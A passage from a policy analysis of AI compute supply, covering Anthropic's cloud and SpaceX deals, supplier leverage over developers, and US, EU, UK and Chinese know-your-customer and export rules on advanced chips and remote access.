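Anthropic has spread its business more widely. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists Anthropic's $30 billion commitment to Azure in November 2025, when Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest in the company. It also lists another $5 billion investment from Amazon in April 2026, with up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reaches certain milestones. Three of the biggest cloud companies now have a financial interest in Anthropic, and each also develops AI models that compete with Claude.

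Committed spending has grown very large. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's own customers have made no comparable commitment and can leave at any time.

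These commitments affect both sides' bargaining power. If Google demanded a change to Claude and Anthropic moved its work elsewhere in protest, Anthropic might have to pay for the same computing twice. The cost of leaving, *s* in the bargaining model, is therefore very high. But Google could enforce such a demand only if the contract let it withhold the chips, and it would risk more than $100 billion of revenue. Long commitments probably make it harder for either side to change the terms after signing, which makes the initial terms more important.

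A large part of Anthropic's future supply is less certain. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion of arrangements that either side may be able to terminate or that depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals. Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), which would make it less dependent on cloud providers.

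### SpaceX and Anthropic

Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX is the only one of these deals in which a supplier has publicly claimed the right to take back compute because of what an AI system does. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, which has over 300 megawatts of capacity. The announcement gave no price, duration or exit terms. Those details emerged over the following months, mainly because both companies were preparing to go public and had to make disclosures to investors.

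| Account | Payment | End of term | When either side can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX filing, 20 May | $1.25 billion a month | May 2029 | On 90 days' notice |
| Elon Musk, late May | Not stated | After 180 days | On 90 days' notice |
| SpaceX prospectus, 12 June | $1.25 billion a month | May 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after the first three months |
| Anthropic filing, 26 October | About $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity | During 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for another |

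After the May filing, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) described a three-year agreement. Musk then wrote that SpaceX had committed to only 180 days. Six months of rent would be at most $7.5 billion, a sixth of the reported total, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.

The June prospectus largely resolves this conflict. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings and found that SpaceX had added an initial period of three months before anyone could give notice, which its May version did not mention. Three months plus 90 days' notice is about 180 days, so Musk was apparently describing the shortest time the deal could last, while the filing gave the date it would end if nobody cancelled. Both descriptions were defensible, but either one alone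 would have given an investor a very different idea of how secure Anthropic's compute was.

The companies later expanded the deal and made it harder to end. By October, Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion, and neither side could give notice of termination before January 2027. One agreement can now end around April 2027 at the earliest, and the other around the end of May.

#### The claim about harm to humanity

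In the posts claiming this right, which Willison quotes, Musk also explained the decision to rent to Anthropic. Musk, who had called the company "evil" three months earlier, wrote that he had spent time with its senior staff to learn how they try to make Claude good for humanity, and had come away impressed. He compared the arrangement to SpaceX's practice of launching competitors' satellites on fair terms.

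No public document has since confirmed that the contract lets SpaceX reclaim the compute on these grounds. But SpaceX may not have needed such a clause in the original agreement. When the SEC's staff asked why SpaceX had not filed the contracts, its lawyers answered that either party could leave on 90 days' notice "without adverse contractual consequences". After the first three months, SpaceX could therefore have taken the chips back for any reason, and a clause about harm to humanity would only have let it do so faster.

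If the clause exists, the October terms make it more important. SpaceX cannot use its ordinary right to terminate until the initial periods end, so a separate right to act on harm could be its only way to withdraw the chips from a customer that had kept to the contract. Under OpenAI's arrangement with CoreWeave, by contrast, the provider cannot cut off a customer even for unlawful use.

In late May Musk gave a more ordinary reason for wanting the compute back. Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short contract term and might need the capacity itself if compute became very scarce, in which case it would give Anthropic a reasonable way out. That would put SpaceX's own needs first, regardless of how Claude behaves. Anthropic would lose the same chips either way, and outsiders might find it hard to tell which reason had prompted the decision.

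Gene Munster, an investor who spoke to Roytburg, gave the deal an 80% chance of still existing in two years. He thought the risk came less from the wording of any provision than from Musk's habit of changing course. Formal terms may be a poor guide to how a supplier will behave when one person can make the decision and has publicly reversed their opinion of the customer within a few months.

#### How much leverage SpaceX has

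PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move off SpaceX's chips would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion in spare capacity, engineering work and slower service. This is a rough value for *s* at the deal's mid-2026 size, and it equaled two to four months of rent. Most safety tests cost far less, so Anthropic would probably have agreed if SpaceX had made outside testing of Claude a condition of staying.

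SpaceX would also have a lot to lose from a break with Anthropic, which accounted for 34.5% of its revenue, or about $5 billion, in the third quarter of 2026, according to a Bloomberg report described in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). SpaceX told the SEC that it could easily find other customers for the capacity because frontier compute was scarce. If so, it can threaten Anthropic without risking much revenue. But SpaceX was trying to show that its business didn't depend on the Anthropic contracts, so it had reason to make replacing Anthropic sound easy.

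SpaceX's terms with Google are more conventional. Google will pay $920 million a month until mid-2029. *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Google could terminate the contract after a one-month grace period if SpaceX failed to provide the chips by 30 September. One would expect such a condition in a contract between two companies that each want to make money from the deal.

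#### Running Claude or training it

The deal immediately let Anthropic raise the usage limits for Claude Code, its programming tool, and for businesses that build on its Opus models. Colossus 1 was poorly suited to training anyway, partly because it mixed chip types and partly because SpaceX had struggled with delays in the connections to its other data centres, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

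Compute for inference can still affect whose alignment preferences prevail. A model reaches few people if its developer can't afford to run it, however well trained it is. By renting out Colossus 1, which Grok had too few users to fill, SpaceX helped spread the values Anthropic had trained into Claude. If SpaceX took the chips back, Claude would still refuse the same requests, but its users would face tighter limits or slower service, and some would presumably switch to another company's model.

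The later agreements may have made SpaceX more important to Anthropic's future models. By June they covered about 325,000 chips across both Colossus sites, including Colossus 2, where SpaceX was training Grok 5. It is unclear how much of this capacity Anthropic uses for training. The more it uses for training, the more a withdrawal could delay the next Claude as well as restrict the current one.

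#### What remains secret

The public knows this much about the SpaceX deal largely because both companies wanted to sell shares. But SpaceX argued that it did not have to file the contracts themselves, and by the end of October none of its filings since the June prospectus had named Anthropic. Most private AI companies and their suppliers have no such disclosure duties, so a supplier could have a right to demand safety tests or veto a release without anyone outside the two companies knowing.

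Published contracts have gaps too. CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI makes its terms confidential, and CoreWeave needs OpenAI's consent to file them with a regulator such as the SEC. The published version omits the length of most notice periods and several whole passages. The companies also put the details of each purchase in separate order forms, and the agreement classes the terms of those forms as CoreWeave's confidential information. If an order form conflicts with the main agreement, the order form generally takes precedence.

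## What know-your-customer and export rules require

A regulator's binding demand overrides even OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave, so governments could impose conditions on a frontier developer that its supplier has no right to impose. American officials and legislators have drafted several sets of rules on access to advanced chips since 2021, but those in force depend on who the customer is and where its parent company is headquartered, and none of them requires anyone to test a model.

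### Identity checks on foreign cloud customers

The first attempt at know-your-customer rules for cloud providers was a response to hacking. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, hackers linked to Russia got into American government networks, partly through Microsoft's cloud services. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The order itself placed no duty on companies. The work stalled early in the Biden administration after the industry objected, according to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024).

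Commerce returned to the idea in January 2024 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which combined the 2021 order with President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. The proposal would have covered every American provider of "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented servers, storage and networks on which customers run their own software. Providers would also have had to make their foreign resellers comply.

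AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the full text of the rule under *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would have had to collect the name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses of the customer and each foreign beneficial owner. If the customer and all its owners were American, the provider would have had nothing more to do. Egan and Heim wanted checks only above a high compute threshold, but Commerce's rule would have applied even to a foreigner renting one small server.

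Providers would also have had 15 days to report any transaction that could lead to a foreign person training a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The report would have included the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, the customer's methods of protecting the trained weights and any serious security breaches in the past four years. An American cloud company would also have had to report paying for a stake in a foreign developer partly in computing credits, if it had reason to believe the developer would use them to train such a model. Commerce left the technical definition of a reportable model to later guidance, so readers could not tell from the proposal how many training runs it would cover.

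Commerce could also have banned or set conditions on accounts from a particular country or person, if it had reasonable grounds to think they were using American cloud services for cyberattacks. But providers would not have had to act until 180 days after the decision. Reflection trained Beam in about eight weeks, so a customer could have finished three training runs of that length in that time.

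Akin's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024) adds that providers would have had to certify their compliance every year. A violation could have cost $250,000 or twice the transaction's value, whichever was greater, and wilful violators would have faced up to 20 years in prison.

These penalties would have enforced identification and reporting. A foreign developer with poor security would have had to disclose this through its provider, but the proposal set no security standard. Allison and Triolo also doubted that providers could learn much about training practices except by asking their customers.

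The consultation closed on 29 April 2024, and Commerce has apparently never finalised the rule. Two years later, Digital Policy Alert's *Executive Order for Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) providers* still listed it as under consideration. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the reports on training runs. The 2021 order could still support the identity checks, but American cloud providers have no general federal duty to identify their customers nearly six years after Trump signed it.

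### California's attempt

California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, would have required operators of very large computing clusters to check customers regardless of nationality. It covered clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100 chips. When a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity and business purpose and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. Under the bill's main definition, a covered model was one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train.

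The operator also had to be able to shut down everything the customer was training or running on the cluster. This was more direct control than anything in the federal proposal, though the bill did not require operators to check a model's safety before renting out their chips. It required developers to write safety protocols and hire outside auditors.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. SB 53 left out SB 1047's customer checks, so California now regulates frontier developers without involving their compute suppliers.

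### Export rules before November 2026

Export controls, unlike KYC rules, require a seller to get a licence before sending certain chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can refuse the licence or attach conditions to it. The most ambitious scheme of this kind was the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS set out in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the last days of the Biden administration.

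The rule required licences for advanced chips worldwide and divided countries into three tiers. Close allies in the first tier could buy fairly freely. The third tier was Macau and the 22 countries then in "Country Group D:5", the export rules' list of countries under an American arms embargo, which includes China, Russia and Iran. All other countries were in the second tier, and each faced a national quota. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the quota as 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in American export rules. That was roughly 50,000 high-end chips, and a country could double its quota by giving the American government certain assurances. Small orders were exempt, but JD Supra notes that exporters still had to notify BIS before any such shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200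 high-end chips.

Data-centre operators could apply for approval to import chips without individual licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security would have required them to have no ties to certain foreign militaries and intelligence services, and to show either a record of respecting human rights or a credible plan to do so. This requirement came closer than any other American rule on compute to a test of a supplier's values, but it applied to the company that ran the data centre and did not cover how its customers' models behaved.

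The Diffusion Rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, and National Law Review mentions guidance on warning signs for cloud providers whose customers train large models. These measures had little chance to work because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Companies had been due to comply by 15 May, according to Faegre Drinker (2025).

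The Diffusion Rule remained law for the next 18 months, but BIS ignored it. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, decided in May 2026 that the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. BIS formally repealed it in November 2026.

The US government made export decisions case by case. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes approvals that depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Commerce Department drafted a worldwide permit system for AI chips but withdrew it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

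#### Chips for China, with conditions

In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell some advanced chips to China, and began considering each application on its merits. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second to qualify. Nvidia's H200 meets these limits, but the company's newer and more powerful chips do not.

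The conditions, set out in the Federal Register, give American buyers priority. A seller's total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States, and the sales may not divert manufacturing capacity from American orders. The Chinese buyer must also run "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to stop unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. In effect, a Chinese cloud company must screen its customers on behalf of the American government, looking for companies that are on American blacklists or have links to foreign militaries.

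An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export to confirm they are no more powerful than the seller has stated. The rule requires no other product testing. A Chinese developer that passes the KYC check can use the chips to train a model with any values it likes, subject to Chinese law.

### Why renting a chip was not an export

American export law regulates goods, software and technology, which it calls "items". When a customer in Shanghai sends a computing job to a chip in Malaysia, the chip stays in Malaysia and only the results go to Shanghai. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power in this way is not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

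BIS guidance from May 2026, reported by Quartz (2026), confirmed that since November 2023 sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China or to their foreign subsidiaries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that this requirement predates the Diffusion Rule, so it remained in force after the decision not to enforce that rule. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not buy an H100 without an American licence, but it could rent one from a local data centre.

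The Chinese magazine Caijing listed three limits on renting in its August 2026 article *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*: a company on an American blacklist could not rent controlled chips without permission, nobody could obtain compute by hiding the real customer behind a shell company, and nobody could smuggle the chips into China. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* adds that some cloud services could already require a licence under BIS's "catch-all" controls, which concern weapons and military uses. An ordinary Chinese AI company could avoid all of these restrictions by renting openly for commercial purposes.

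The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Act would let BIS require licences and impose penalties for remote access to controlled items. Freshfields notes that it defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network from a different location. The Act wouldn't ban anything by itself, because BIS would still have to write the rules. Under the House text, BIS would have to keep the relevant committees informed about planned rules but would not need their approval.

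The House and Senate have different versions of the Remote Access Security Act. The Senate text covers only infrastructure as a service. IAPS, a think tank that supports the bill, warns in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that a company could then escape the controls by training its model on a managed platform instead of renting bare chips. The House text also covers finished software, which IAPS thinks could give BIS clear authority over access to American AI models. With that authority, the government could choose which foreigners may use a model such as Claude, as well as which ones may train a competitor.

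The Act was still before the Senate in August 2026. Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, had followed it in June.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), without waiting for the Senate. The rule took effect on 19 November. Unusually, BIS disclaimed authorship in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

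#### A licence for the chips, not the cloud service

The rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go to a data centre that provides a significant amount of compute to companies from restricted countries. It does not require a licence to sell cloud computing. Suppose a Thai cloud company orders 5,000 chips and plans to rent 2,000 of them to a developer in Beijing. The company shipping the chips needs a licence for the whole order, and if BIS refuses, the Thai company will not receive any of them.

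The Thai company might instead fill its data centre with local customers and sign the Beijing developer a year later. BIS treats this change of use as a new transfer of the chips, so the owner or operator would then need a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that this applies even to a company that had no part in the original export. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the licence requirement, although export rules often exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content.

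Under American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly likely, so suppliers can't avoid liability by not asking questions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including whether they have direct or indirect owners from a restricted country. This knowledge standard therefore creates a know-your-customer duty for much of the industry, even though the Commerce Department never finished its know-your-customer proposal.

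A chip that an American company buys and installs in Virginia never leaves the country, so renting it to a Chinese developer does not appear to require a licence under this rule. The 2024 proposal would have made the provider identify the developer, and the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control the developer's access to the chip.

#### Headquarters and ultimate parents

The restrictions cover companies that are headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is, so a Chinese developer can't avoid them by renting through its Singapore subsidiary. They also cover compute supplied indirectly to, or "for", such a company, so the developer can't avoid them by having an intermediary rent the chips and pass on the access.

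The restrictions depend on a company's nationality, so they do not cover Chinese engineers working for a French company. Companies might respond by moving their headquarters, just as some got round earlier rules by using foreign subsidiaries and rented data centres.

#### The threshold and linked data centres

A significant amount of compute means more than 12 million aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all the chips. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres are linked if their operator networks them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Without this provision, a cloud company could split a large cluster among small buildings and stay below the limit in each.

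A developer could still rent smaller amounts of compute from several unconnected companies. Combining them into one training run would be technically difficult, and it is unclear whether connecting them over the internet for that purpose would count as linking them. This uncertainty matters more if developers learn to spread training over many sites, as Rahman argues they may.

#### Recommendation systems

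Commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers or posts to social media users, are exempt. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, could presumably keep renting foreign chips to rank videos, but its suppliers would need a licence before it used large numbers of those chips to train a chatbot.

BIS exempts recommendation systems because, it says, they do not pose the same threat to national security. Yet the dangers it lists to justify the rule include "weaponized disinformation", and a system that decides what hundreds of millions of people see could help spread it. The exemption suggests that BIS is more worried about weapons and cyberattacks than about the values built into commercial AI. The exemption also requires operators to know what a customer runs on the chips, which is harder to check than who the customer is.

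#### Five more countries

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers there will divert chips to restricted countries. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly.

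A Malaysian startup that wants its own cluster therefore needs American permission, but Amazon can bring the same chips into Malaysia without a licence and rent them to that startup. This gives developers in the five countries a reason to rely on American cloud companies and accept their contract terms. That reliance could affect who controls local AI development even where nobody involved is connected to China.

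#### Ninety days for existing operators

Data centres that already served restricted customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or stop. An operator that does neither will "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews each application individually and could take longer than 90 days, so even an operator that applies promptly may have to choose between its Chinese customers and its future supply of chips.

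### The dispute over BIS's authority

BIS has a reasonable legal argument for licensing the chips. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it regulate items according to who will use them and for what. BIS has also long treated a change of use or user within a foreign country as a kind of transfer. A condition on the use of a chip in a Malaysian data centre looks much like one on the use of a machine tool in a Malaysian factory.

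Critics can reply that a data centre transfers nothing when it signs a new customer, because the chip keeps the same owner and stays in the same rack. BIS told the industry for 17 years that selling computing power was not an export, and a licence that depends on every future cloud customer comes close to regulating that service. Wiley thinks the rule "materially narrows" the old exemption for cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it.

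The Remote Access Security Act strengthens this objection, because a new law would seem unnecessary if BIS already had the power to control remote access. IAPS describes the Act as necessary to secure BIS's authority over cloud compute, so even supporters of stricter controls see some legal risk. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) refers more cautiously to what many perceive as a gap. One could also read the Act as confirming a power BIS already has and extending it to cases such as data centres inside the United States.

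BIS has its strongest legal basis when it regulates new shipments, because licensing chip exports is an ordinary use of its powers. Its legal basis is weaker for chips that were already serving Chinese customers before the rule, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about the legal status of those earlier arrangements "contestable". This may explain why the penalty for missing the 90-day deadline is the loss of future chips rather than an order to disconnect the customer.

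A court may not settle the question soon. The 2018 Act exempts most of BIS's decisions from the usual procedures for challenging regulations, so a court might first hear the argument when a company defends itself against a BIS penalty. Few data-centre operators will want to risk a penalty while they depend on BIS to approve their shipments.

### What 12 million TPP can train

TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s.

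In theory, these chips could perform 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. Training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that speed, or 3 × 10^17 operations per second. At that rate, a developer could perform roughly 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). This is about a quarter of 10^25, the level above which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

The answer changes if the developer trains for longer or uses less precise arithmetic. An H100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but its TPP is the same at both precisions because an 8-bit operation has half as many bits. The table assumes 40% utilisation throughout, which may be optimistic for 8-bit training.

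| Training on 12 million TPP of H100s | Total operations | Share of the EU's 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days, 16-bit | 2.3 × 10^24 | 23% |
| 90 days, 8-bit | 4.7 × 10^24 | 47% |
| One year, 16-bit | 9.5 × 10^24 | 95% |
| One year, 8-bit | 1.9 × 10^25 | 189% |

The American threshold limits how fast a customer can compute, while the EU's counts the total computation used to train a model. A developer willing to train slowly could therefore pass the EU threshold without its supplier needing a licence. At 16-bit precision, this would take almost 13 months, and competitors would probably have released several better models by then. Reaching 10^26 operations would take more than ten years.

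DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. The training took about 2.8 million chip-hours. The cluster was 2.7 times the new limit of about 760 chips. At that limit, the same work would take about five months instead of two, so the rule would slow such a project but not prevent it.

The BIS threshold is much more restrictive at the current frontier. Even if Reflection had trained Beam on H100s rather than the faster GB300s, its initial cluster of 6,144 chips would have been eight times the limit. SB 1047's customer checks would have applied only to clusters at least about 130 times the BIS threshold. California was trying to identify the few customers who could train the world's most expensive models, while BIS wants to oversee mid-sized projects too.

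The BIS threshold also applies to chips used to run models. A Chinese developer that trains a model at home and serves foreign users from rented chips abroad could easily need more than 760 H100s if the model is popular. Its suppliers would then need a licence, so the rule could limit how many people use a Chinese model as well as who can train one.

### Identity, nationality or safety

The table sorts the American rules by what they test. The safety column covers any requirement about the model or how a developer or data centre protects it.

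| Rule | Position in late 2026 | Identity | Nationality | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 executive order | Led to no binding rule | Yes | Foreign customers only | No |
| January 2024 KYC proposal | Apparently not finalised | Yes | Foreign customers only, with possible bans by country | Reports on training and security, but no standard to meet |
| SB 1047's customer checks | Vetoed | Yes | No | Supplier must be able to shut down the customer's models |
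| AI Diffusion Rule | Never enforced, now repealed | Yes | Yes, in three tiers | Security requirements for approved data centres |
| January 2026 rule on chips for China | In force | Yes, by the Chinese buyer | Yes | No |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House only | Left to later rules | Foreign users only | Left to later rules |
| November 2026 rule | In force | Yes, including ownership | Yes, by headquarters | No |

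Both rules in force use identity checks to screen customers by nationality. They make it harder for Chinese developers to train and run large models, but they let American developers, who build most of the leading models, get compute regardless of their safety practices.

Supporters might say that nationality is a reasonable guide to danger. BIS is worried about AI that helps a hostile government develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and for that threat, who controls the model matters more than whether it refuses a stranger's request. This is a good argument for an export rule, but it doesn't address accidents or models that behave badly despite their developers' intentions, which can happen in any country.

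Safety conditions are most likely to appear in individual licences. BIS reviews applications under the November rule case by case, so it could approve a data centre's Chinese customer on condition that an outside laboratory tests the customer's model. The government does attach conditions to particular deals, such as the security and reporting requirements that Morgan Lewis describes. But export licences are usually confidential, so the public might never learn of such a condition.

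### Suppliers' duties in the EU, the UK and China

European law puts its safety requirements on developers. Under the EU's AI Act, a company whose model took more than 10^25 operations to train must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply to any such model on the European market, wherever the developer trained it. The Act does not require the company that rented out the chips to identify the developer or check that it complied.

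The EU has done more to reduce cloud providers' power over their customers. Its Data Act generally lets a customer start switching providers with no more than two months' notice, and it bans switching fees from January 2027, though providers can still charge penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. In the bargaining model, these rules lower *s*, the cost of leaving, and make it harder for a provider to impose its own safety conditions.

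Britain has no general know-your-customer rule for cloud providers and no compute threshold for AI models. Its cybersecurity regulations require cloud companies to manage risks to their own services and report serious incidents. Ministers can also block takeovers of companies that work on AI or advanced computing hardware, which gives them some control over who owns a compute supplier but very little over who rents from it.

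China is the strictest of the three about identity. Its Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to verify users' real names for many services, and Chinese cloud companies routinely demand identity documents or business registration before providing computing power. The government enforces its views on AI behaviour later, when a developer who wants to offer a chatbot to the public must pass a security assessment that covers the political content of the chatbot's answers.

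## How scarce compute is allocated

Export rules do not limit how much compute American developers can buy or rent. How much they get depends on the few companies that own most of the chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

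Google alone owned about a quarter of the total, equivalent to roughly 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Ownership differs from use, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, while Google and Meta divide theirs between their AI laboratories and the rest of the business. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and inference combined.

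| Developer | Median estimate, in H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Where the chips come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Mostly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Mostly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mostly its parent company |
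| SpaceXAI, which makes Grok | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, and Epoch's figures for Google imply a total of about 20 million. These five developers were therefore using roughly a third of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest ranks posts and advertisements, answers search queries or serves smaller cloud customers, so the big owners could supply another frontier developer if they gave up some other use of their chips.

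Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates how many chips each buyer owns. It works out how many chips were sold from chip makers' revenue, then divides them among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It converts each chip to H100-equivalents by comparing peak speeds at 8-bit arithmetic. It then runs a simulation many times, varying the uncertain inputs, and reports the median and the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles. Epoch acknowledges weaknesses in this method, including that peak speed is a rough guide to real performance and that chip makers may book a sale months before the chips are running.

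The estimates of use also depend on whether they count the compute that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, that choice could change the two developers' totals by 10–25%. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips, so the data are weakest on how much compute a supplier keeps for its own AI. On Epoch's figures, DeepMind could be using 20% to 51% of Google's compute.

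#### The United States and China

Estimates of China's share of AI compute range from 5% to 15%, depending on the method. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Its more recent *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records, which suggest that about 10% of the compute added since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States. An older count of large clusters, which Epoch dates to May 2025, put China's share at 15% and the United States' at about three-quarters.

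Smuggling probably explains part of the difference. The 5% figure leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch estimates at a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Including the median estimate would raise the Chinese share to about 8%. Cluster counts include only the clusters that researchers find. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese data in this count as lower-bound estimates.

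All of these methods show a large American lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one. But *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a cluster's location doesn't show who uses it, since customers can rent many clusters remotely. National shares are therefore a poor guide to whose alignment preferences the chips serve.

### How suppliers choose among customers

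Demand for AI chips has strained the whole supply chain, including memory and packaging, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). When customers want more chips than a supplier has, the supplier loses little by turning some of them away.

Suppose a cloud provider has 10,000 free chips, and two developers each want all of them for a year. One offers $3.00 per chip-hour and the other $2.90. If the provider chooses the second developer, it gives up about $9 million. If the second developer were the only customer, turning it away would cost about $254 million. Scarcity makes it cheap for a supplier to act on its preferences, whether it cares about safety, wants to help a business partner or dislikes a customer.

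Suppliers rarely choose customers on price alone. They often sell compute years ahead and borrow to build the data centre. Lenders want to know that the customer will still be paying in five years, so a long commitment from a large company may be worth more than a higher bid from a startup. Anthropic secured future compute by committing $276 billion to three cloud companies, a sum few other developers could afford.

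Chip makers also consider whether a buyer is ready to use the chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in February 2024 that the company tried to allocate chips fairly and saw no point in sending them to customers whose data centres weren't finished. The rule is sensible, but it favours companies that already have buildings and electricity.

Shareholdings may also affect who gets compute. The cloud companies' investments in OpenAI and Anthropic came with spending commitments and, in some cases, exclusivity. When Nvidia announced in September 2025 that it might invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, it said every customer would remain a priority, with or without an equity stake. Nvidia doesn't publish its order queue, so outsiders can't check this.

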